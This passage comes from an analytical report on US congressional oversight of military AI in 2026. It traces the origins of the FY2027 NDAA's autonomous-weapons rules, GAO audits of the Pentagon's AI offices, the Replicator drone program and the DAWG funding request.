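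The exemptions are broad and include mines, unarmed platforms, non-lethal cyber tools, and weapons that guide themselves to an individual target a human chose before launch. Operator-supervised systems that intercept fast or massed attacks are also exempt, so Michael's example of a space-based interceptor could fall outside the rules if a person supervised it.

A clause near the end could limit the section more than any exemption, because it applies the section's requirements only to lethal autonomous weapons and AI used in lethal targeting. Most surveillance software is neither, so if a court treated the surveillance ban as one of those requirements, the ban might cover almost none of what it appears to cover. The text allows this reading, though the drafters may not have intended it. The section also includes statements that it is not meant to prevent rapid deployment in a crisis or war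 and that it is temporary until the technology matures.

More generally, Section 1653 would require the Secretary to issue regulations within 180 days of enactment that keep every use of force under an identifiable human chain of command. Training would have to test for automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily, and reviews after an attack would have to be able to identify the people responsible. Weapons would have to comply with Directive 3000.09 or its successor, so the department would still write part of the standard.

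### Where the text came from

Ernst questioned Michael about the outdated directive on May 19, and Kelly introduced a bill on June 4. Reed and Chris Coons of Delaware, the senior Democrat on defense appropriations, introduced their own bill on June 8, and the full committee finished its markup two days later. These dates are consistent with the subcommittee's hearing having started the process.

Most of section 1647 follows the Reed-Coons bill, the U.S. Senate's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026* (2026), often word for word. The language on "ultimate human responsibility", the means of intervention and the incident repository comes almost unchanged from Kelly's bill, the U.S. Senate's *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026* (2026). The Arms Control Association reached the same conclusion and noted that Kelly had worked with Representative Suhas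 Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat.

| Issue | Reed and Coons | Kelly | Full committee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard of oversight | "Continuous and rigorous" | "Ultimate human responsibility" | "Appropriate", plus Kelly's phrase |
| Who clears a weapon for fielding | Research under secretary | Test director, for weapons that need no human supervision | Research under secretary or the Secretary's designee |
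| Incident repository | None | Yes, with classified briefings twice a year | Yes, without the briefings |
| Surveillance in the US | Warrant required, unless other law allows the activity | Not covered | No warrant requirement |
| Nuclear weapons | No AI decision to launch | Not covered | No AI decision to launch or detonate |

The committee's changes to Kelly's bill mostly gave the department more freedom. The biggest cut was a requirement that the test director certify any weapon that picks and attacks targets without human supervision before the department could field it. Certification would have come only after an independent team had tried to deceive or jam the weapon. The committee kept the test director's duties but left the decision on fielding with the research under secretary. It also dropped Kelly's requirements for public testing standards and an office to reduce civilian harm.

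One of the dropped Reed-Coons provisions would have been hard to defend in court. It would have exempted some weapons that no human continuously monitors, if the Secretary found them safer than supervised alternatives and no defense committee objected within 30 days. The Supreme Court ruled in 1983 that Congress generally cannot overrule the executive branch without passing a law.

The committee's bill covers all three subjects of Slotkin's bill, but the wording it shares with senators' proposals comes from Reed, Coons and Kelly. The Arms Control Association says the committee's protections against surveillance are less specific than those in the other Democratic senators' proposals. Gillibrand wanted to ban AI from the targeting of nuclear weapons as well as the decision to launch them, but the committee left out the ban on targeting.

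*Ranking Members Coons, Reed introduce bill to require human safeguards* (2026), from Senator Chris Coons' office, presented the bill as a response to the department's attempts to blacklist AI companies that insisted on safeguards. It did not mention the subcommittee or its hearing. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026) likewise tied the rules to the dispute with Anthropic. That dispute began months before May 19 but also took up much of the hearing, so the dispute and the hearing overlap as explanations for the bill.

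The full committee's summary is further evidence that the subcommittee did not write the weapons rules. It lists them under "Cybersecurity, Data, & Artificial Intelligence", and the bill places them in its cyber title.

Dates are weak evidence of who wrote a provision first, because senators can introduce a bill long after they have written it. Section 1634 of the June bill is about insider threats at large AI contractors. Four months later, Gillibrand and the Indiana Republican Jim Banks proposed a separate bill on the same subject. Vincent (2026), in *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*, reported that it would require contractors to tell the department within 72 hours if someone stole a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI system. The two senators may well have supplied the text of Section 1634, even though their own bill came later. Similarly,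 two days is very little time for the committee to adopt a bill as long as Reed and Coons's, so the staffs had probably agreed on most of the text before June 8.

By the test above, section 1647 is known to have originated outside the subcommittee. The subcommittee may have helped less directly. Reed and Kelly questioned Michael on May 19, and he admitted that the directive needed updating, which made it harder for Republicans to defend the existing policy as sufficient. But the public record doesn't show who persuaded the majority to accept the text, or whether Ernst was involved.

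### A robotics command and other AI sections

Section 917 of the bill states that the President "may" establish a Robotic and Autonomous Systems Command, although the Arms Control Association described this as a mandate. The command would be the first new combatant command since Space Command was revived in 2019, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Lawmakers Eye Four-Star Command for Unmanned, Autonomous Systems*. It would train forces, write doctrine and buy small quantities of equipment, with each experimental contract limited to $20 million. It would also become the main authority for operational testing of robotic systems, but the test director would keep control of programs already on that office's oversight list. To run operations in another commander's region, it would need the agreement of that commander or the Secretary. The committee's summary lists the command under Pentagon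 reform and doesn't connect it to the subcommittee.

The cyber title has about a dozen more sections on AI. Section 1645 would require the department to name an official by March 1, 2027, to lead its work on attacks that manipulate AI systems, for example by corrupting their training data. Peters asked DARPA about such attacks in 2021. Other sections would set security standards for AI agents, require contractors to list the models and data in their products, and add many more Chinese companies to the ban in section 1532.

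Three sections in Title II fit the subcommittee's subject matter more closely than the weapons rules do, though subject matter is again the only basis for linking them to the subcommittee. Section 223 would improve DARPA's authority to hire experts, and sections 217 and 219 would limit travel money for Michael's office. In *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA*, Field (2026) found many such travel restrictions in the Senate bill, and they usually last until officials meet a stated demand.

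### Where the bill stands

Senate Democrats blocked the bill in July over the war with Iran. The House passed its own version by 216 votes to 212.

Leaders of both parties were still negotiating at the start of December. Rosenberg and Rainey (2026) reported in *Lawmakers Eye Year-End Megabill to Avert Shutdown, Fund Military* that Senate Majority Leader John Thune took a procedural step on December 3 toward a package combining the NDAA with a temporary spending bill and a farm bill. Government funding runs out on December 11. Thune said the defense bill was in good enough shape to pass if it had "a legislative vehicle," and that the text might be released over the weekend of December 5. The main obstacle was a Democratic proposal to block money for offensive operations against Iran, which President Trump and House Republicans had not accepted.

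The leaders had not released a text by December 3, so it was still unclear whether section 1647 would survive. Negotiators can cut a committee's provisions or add new ones, as they did with section 245 the year before. If Congress doesn't pass the bill before its term ends on January 3, the bill will die, and the full committee will start the next draft under Reed, who co-wrote the weapons rules.

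## Program results, audits and outside assessments

Hearings and bills record what senators asked for. Program results help check whether the Defense Department did what Congress required, and which part of Congress had required it. They are weak evidence about the subcommittee itself, because it doesn't run any programs. The full committee, the House, the appropriators, the Secretary of Defense, the services and the contractors are also involved, and any of them can make a program succeed or fail. Nobody can rerun a program with a stricter subcommittee to see what would have changed, and a canceled project may even be a sign of good oversight.

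### The JAIC's replacement

Deputy Secretary of Defense Kathleen Hicks decided in December 2021 to create the CDAO, which absorbed the JAIC and the department's data office and digital service the next year. AI depends on data and software, and she wanted one official in charge of all three. The merger was the department's own idea. Congress had taken a smaller step about a year earlier in the fiscal 2021 act, which put the deputy secretary in charge of the JAIC.

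The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, examined the department's AI work just before the merger took effect. For *Artificial Intelligence* (2022), GAO auditors reviewed the department's strategies, interviewed officials and ran a department-wide survey. They found that its nine AI strategies and plans did not fully describe the resources and risks involved. The department's inventory of AI projects left out classified work, and the department had no overall plan for completing the inventory and no finished guidance on which office was responsible for what. Shanahan had described much the same weakness to the subcommittee three years earlier.

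The department agreed with all seven of GAO's recommendations, and GAO has closed six, though closing a recommendation doesn't always mean the program succeeded. GAO had asked for a plan to bring users onto the Joint Common Foundation, a shared platform for developing AI. The department produced a plan, merged parts of the platform into another system and later stopped supporting the platform. GAO still counted the recommendation as implemented because users had adopted the alternatives. The plan for the inventory met GAO's standard only after the White House budget office asked for something similar, following an October 2023 executive order on AI.

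The recommendation still open calls for a directive defining each office's role in AI, and it is the one closest to Shanahan's problem. The CDAO issued a charter in November 2024, but the department reorganized the office in August 2025 and ordered a new version. In August 2026, officials told GAO they expected to finish in April 2027, five years after the audit.

### Buying AI and finding the people to run it

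For *Artificial Intelligence* (June 2023), GAO asked 13 companies how they buy AI and compared their answers with Defense Department documents. Many defense offices were already buying or using AI, but there was no department-wide guidance on how to do so and no timetable for writing any. All four of GAO's recommendations remain open, although the department has partly addressed one. The other three ask the Army, Navy and Air Force to write their own guidance after the department issues its own, so the department's delay has held them up.

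GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (December 2023) found that the Defense Department could not fully identify who belonged to its AI workforce or which jobs required AI skills. That makes it hard to judge the direct-hiring authority that an Army general had told the subcommittee his service was using "liberally". The department planned to label AI jobs in its personnel systems by September 2026, but said it needed more money to carry out GAO's recommendation. As of September 2025, it had given GAO no further update.

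The DoD Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of the Effectiveness of the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office's* (2024) also found that the CDAO was late in producing required work.

The DIU had a better record of results but no good way to judge them. GAO's *Defense Innovation Unit* (2025) counted 450 prototype awards to companies between fiscal 2016 and 2023, and the DIU reported that 51 percent of completed prototypes had gone on to production. Auditors reviewed the unit's data and documents, examined six of its more expensive projects in detail and interviewed officials. The DIU had promised in 2023 to concentrate on the military's most critical needs but had set no measurable goals for doing so. Brown said in 2022 that DIU successes made up less than 1 percent of the procurement budget. Both figures can be true, because half the prototypes can reach production and still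 lead to small purchases.

More recently, GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (April 2026) examined 13 AI purchases at the Defense Department and three other agencies. It found that none of the four agencies systematically collected lessons from such purchases, including lessons about contract terms. At the time, the department was in a dispute with Anthropic over contract terms.

| Subject of the GAO audit | Who asked for it | Recommendations to the department | Still open |
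|---|---|---|---|
| AI strategy and inventory (2022) | House report on the fiscal 2021 NDAA | 7 | 1 |
| Guidance on buying AI (2023) | Senate report on the fiscal 2021 NDAA | 4 | 4 |
| AI workforce (2023) | House report on the fiscal 2022 NDAA | 3 | 3 |
| DIU (2025) | Two congressional reports | 6 | 6 |
| Lessons from AI purchases (2026) | A request to GAO | 1 | 1 |

By this count, the department has yet to complete 15 of the 21 recommendations. Some may be further along than the table shows, since GAO last updated its DIU entries in May 2025. Only the audit of buying guidance clearly began with a Senate request, which appeared in the report accompanying the full committee's bill. The subcommittee may have drafted that request, but the request does not identify its author.

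### Three offices under one official

DARPA already reported to the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering when the department moved the CDAO under that office in August 2025. By the May 2026 hearing, Under Secretary Michael also led the DIU. The department also made these decisions itself, although Congress had created Michael's position and was already asking whether the office worked. A House report on the fiscal 2024 NDAA required GAO to review how the office manages innovation spending and to suggest changes in the law, according to *Defense Research and Engineering*, a presentation by Smith, a GAO analyst.

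The resulting audit, GAO's *Defense Research and Engineering* (2026), comes closest to answering Kaine's 2021 question to four officials about whether splitting the old acquisition office had worked. GAO found that the services' technology strategies did not always match the department's. The research office also lacked detailed and timely information about the services' budgets, so it could not tell whether their priorities matched its own. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported in February 2026 that GAO wanted the under secretary to have power to certify the services' research budgets. The services replied that this would add a burdensome and unnecessary layer of bureaucracy. Michael has therefore gained control of the innovation offices faster than influence over the services' spending.

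### Replicator

On August 28, 2023, Hicks announced Replicator, under which the department would field thousands of uncrewed systems by August 2025. Most would be "attritable", or cheap enough that commanders could accept losing them. The Congressional Research Service's *DOD Replicator Initiative* (2026) sets out the reasoning. Large numbers of cheap systems would offset China's advantage in ships, missiles and troops, spread US forces over many targets, and push an enemy into firing expensive missiles at inexpensive drones.

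The department missed the target. It had fielded hundreds of systems by the deadline, according to one former defense official whom the Congressional Research Service relied on. Several current and former officials told DefenseScoop (2025) the same. The Washington Times (2025) reported that the exact number is secret, so the size of the shortfall is uncertain, but no official has publicly said that troops received thousands of systems.

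In Maher (2025), *Former Replicator-1 chief says 'mission accomplished' amid mass drone fielding deadline*, T.S. Allen, who directed the first phase until a few months before the deadline, defended the program, saying the goal had been on track when he left. Officials told MeriTalk that the program had put thousands more drones on contract besides the hundreds delivered. Those contracts are real progress, but the program had promised to field the drones, and commanders cannot yet use the ones still on order.

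Supporters also argue that Replicator mattered most because it changed how the department buys equipment. In *Move Fast and Scale*, Hicks and Sherman draw lessons from it about setting goals and aligning incentives. They know the program well but are not neutral, because Hicks launched it and Sherman wrote her speeches. Their claim is also harder to check than a drone count.

In June 2025, two months before the deadline, Secretary of Defense Pete Hegseth gave Congress an optimistic account of Replicator. He testified that it had "made enormous strides towards delivering and fielding multiple thousands of unmanned systems", according to Responsible Statecraft. The statement was easy to misunderstand because it did not quite claim that the thousands of systems had arrived. Some members of Congress had complained that they struggled to get information about the program and had asked for briefings,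 which the department was reportedly providing.

In October 2023, the defense analyst Bill Greenwalt warned a House Armed Services Committee hearing that the department's purchasing system could not meet Replicator's timetable except in very limited circumstances and outside the normal rules. Congress could have ordered regular reports or a GAO audit of the program, as the Congressional Research Service pointed out. In July 2024, the inspector general announced an inquiry into whether the chosen systems suited their intended missions, and it was still under way in January 2026.

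Defense One (2026) attributed Replicator's troubles partly to congressional criticism, along with inconsistent funding and the lack of a permanent home. Criticism is the least convincing of these causes, because the program had already stalled when lawmakers criticized it. Inconsistent funding is more plausible. The department asked to move $300 million from other programs in fiscal 2023, obtained $200 million for 2024 and requested $500 million for 2025, so Replicator depended on a new funding decision each year.

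In November 2025 the Pentagon told The Washington Times (2025) that the "entire" Replicator portfolio had moved from the DIU to DAWG, within US Special Operations Command. That was an overstatement, because Hegseth had already given the program's second phase, on defending against small drones, to a separate task force in August. The main program stayed under the subcommittee's oversight, which covers Special Operations Command as well as defense technology.

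### DAWG's money

DAWG received $225.9 million in fiscal 2026, and the department requested $54.6 billion for 2027. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon officials broadly detail $55 billion drone plan under DAWG* (2026) put the increase at 24,070 percent, which makes the request about 242 times the 2026 amount. The rounded numbers Ernst used at the May hearing, quoted in The Cipher Brief's *AI, Autonomous Weapons, and the Pentagon's $55 Billion Bet on Future War*, give 244 times.

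Only $1 billion of the request was in the regular budget. The other $53.6 billion depended on a reconciliation bill, a budget measure that can't be filibustered and so needs only a simple majority in the Senate. The Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 NDAA* (2026) notes that the NDAA's totals exclude all $350 billion in defense money that the administration sought through reconciliation. The committees therefore never had to vote on most of DAWG's money in their regular bills.

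| Request or bill for fiscal 2027 | Regular annual money | One-time reconciliation money |
|---|---|---|
| Department's request | $1.0 billion | $53.6 billion |
| NDAA passed by the House | $1.0 billion | Outside the bill |
| Full committee's NDAA | $1.0 billion | Outside the bill |
| House Appropriations Committee's bill | $1.0 billion | Outside the bill |
| Senate appropriators' draft | "Additional" $3 billion | Outside the bill |

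The first four rows come from the Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 Defense Budget* (2026). The committees approved all the annual money the department requested for DAWG, but that $1 billion was less than 2 percent of the total request. They did not reject the program, since $1 billion would be more than four times the 2026 amount, but they also did not endorse spending $54.6 billion on it.

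The Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) prepared its own draft bill in mid-November. The committee Republicans' summary, *Defense, 2027*, describes the $3 billion as a way to build more of DAWG's work into the annual budget, and the draft spreads the money across the services. It isn't clear whether this is in addition to the $1 billion request. If it is, the $4 billion total would still be about 7 percent of what the department wanted.

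Jules Hurst, who was acting as the department's comptroller, defended the use of reconciliation at a briefing in April, saying it gave the department more choice about when to commit the money and suited one-time increases and fast-changing technology. In the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027*, senators objected that companies invest when they expect steady annual funding. They added that almost a year after the 2025 reconciliation law passed, the department had committed only half of its defense money. That delay weakens the argument that reconciliation suits fast-changing technology, though the freedom to commit money later was part of Hurst's case.

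Congress is now unlikely to approve the $53.6 billion. To decide the matter themselves, Republicans would have to pass a reconciliation bill before they lose the Senate in January. The subcommittee had little say because the department had already requested nearly all the money outside the annual bill that the subcommittee helps write.

### Reports the department owes Congress

Section 837 of the full committee's bill would limit DAWG's funds and the Secretary's travel money until the department delivers reports that earlier NDAAs required. The Congressional Research Service describes the provision but doesn't name the missing reports.

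Section 1066 of the fiscal 2025 National Defense Authorization Act requires an annual report on approved and deployed lethal autonomous weapons. The public record doesn't show whether the Defense Department has delivered it. The defense committees could have received it in classified form, so the lack of a public record isn't good evidence that the department broke the law.

### Disagreement over stronger limits

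Outside groups have mostly judged Congress or the full committee and have not singled out the subcommittee. Allison McManus of the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, addressed Congress as a whole in the center's *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI*, published on October 22, 2026. She called for robust guardrails in the fiscal 2027 NDAA requiring the department to protect safety and ethics and meet its legal obligations as it develops military AI.

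The Arms Control Association considered the full committee's rules on autonomous weapons less restrictive than they might appear. In its reading, the committee emphasized human judgment but largely endorsed the Defense Department's embrace of lethal autonomous weapons, and urged the department to "maximize uses" of the technology.

Those conditions depend heavily on the test director's office, which the administration has already cut. Defense News' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight*, citing a GAO audit, reported that in May 2025 Hegseth ordered the office reduced from 126 authorized civilian positions to 30 and ended its contractor support within seven days. In February 2026 the office was overseeing only 15 of about 110 active programs on a fast-track path for prototyping and fielding weapons. Its staff warned that the services could use such paths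 to avoid the realistic testing the law requires. Hegseth expected the cuts to save $300 million a year and said they would improve lethality. Finding a dangerous fault after a weapon reaches troops could cost far more than the cuts save.

The argument against adding rules is mainly about China. Michael told the subcommittee that the United States had a lead of six to 12 months in AI, according to The Cipher Brief. If he is right, a review of several months could use up much of that lead. Michael also expected the rules to change often, which is difficult once Congress has written them into permanent law.

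Replicator only partly supports this argument. Greenwalt blamed purchasing and budgeting rules for the likely delays, and Defense One's explanations also concerned money and organization. Neither blamed the department's reviews of autonomous weapons. Those reviews may have caused undisclosed delays, but speeding up purchasing looks like the more promising way to field drones sooner.

Field compared the two chambers' fiscal 2027 bills and found the House friendlier to industry and the Senate at times more rigid. She also found lawmakers worried that the department wasn't using the flexible powers it already had, as Ernst had complained in 2022. If they are right, loosening the rules further may make little difference until officials use those powers.

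An agency can also accept limits on AI tools and still use them. The White House overruled the department's designation of Anthropic in the case of the National Security Agency, according to news reports cited by The Cipher Brief. The agency's revised contract restricts the use of Anthropic's tools on American citizens' data and drops the "any lawful use" wording that the department had demanded.
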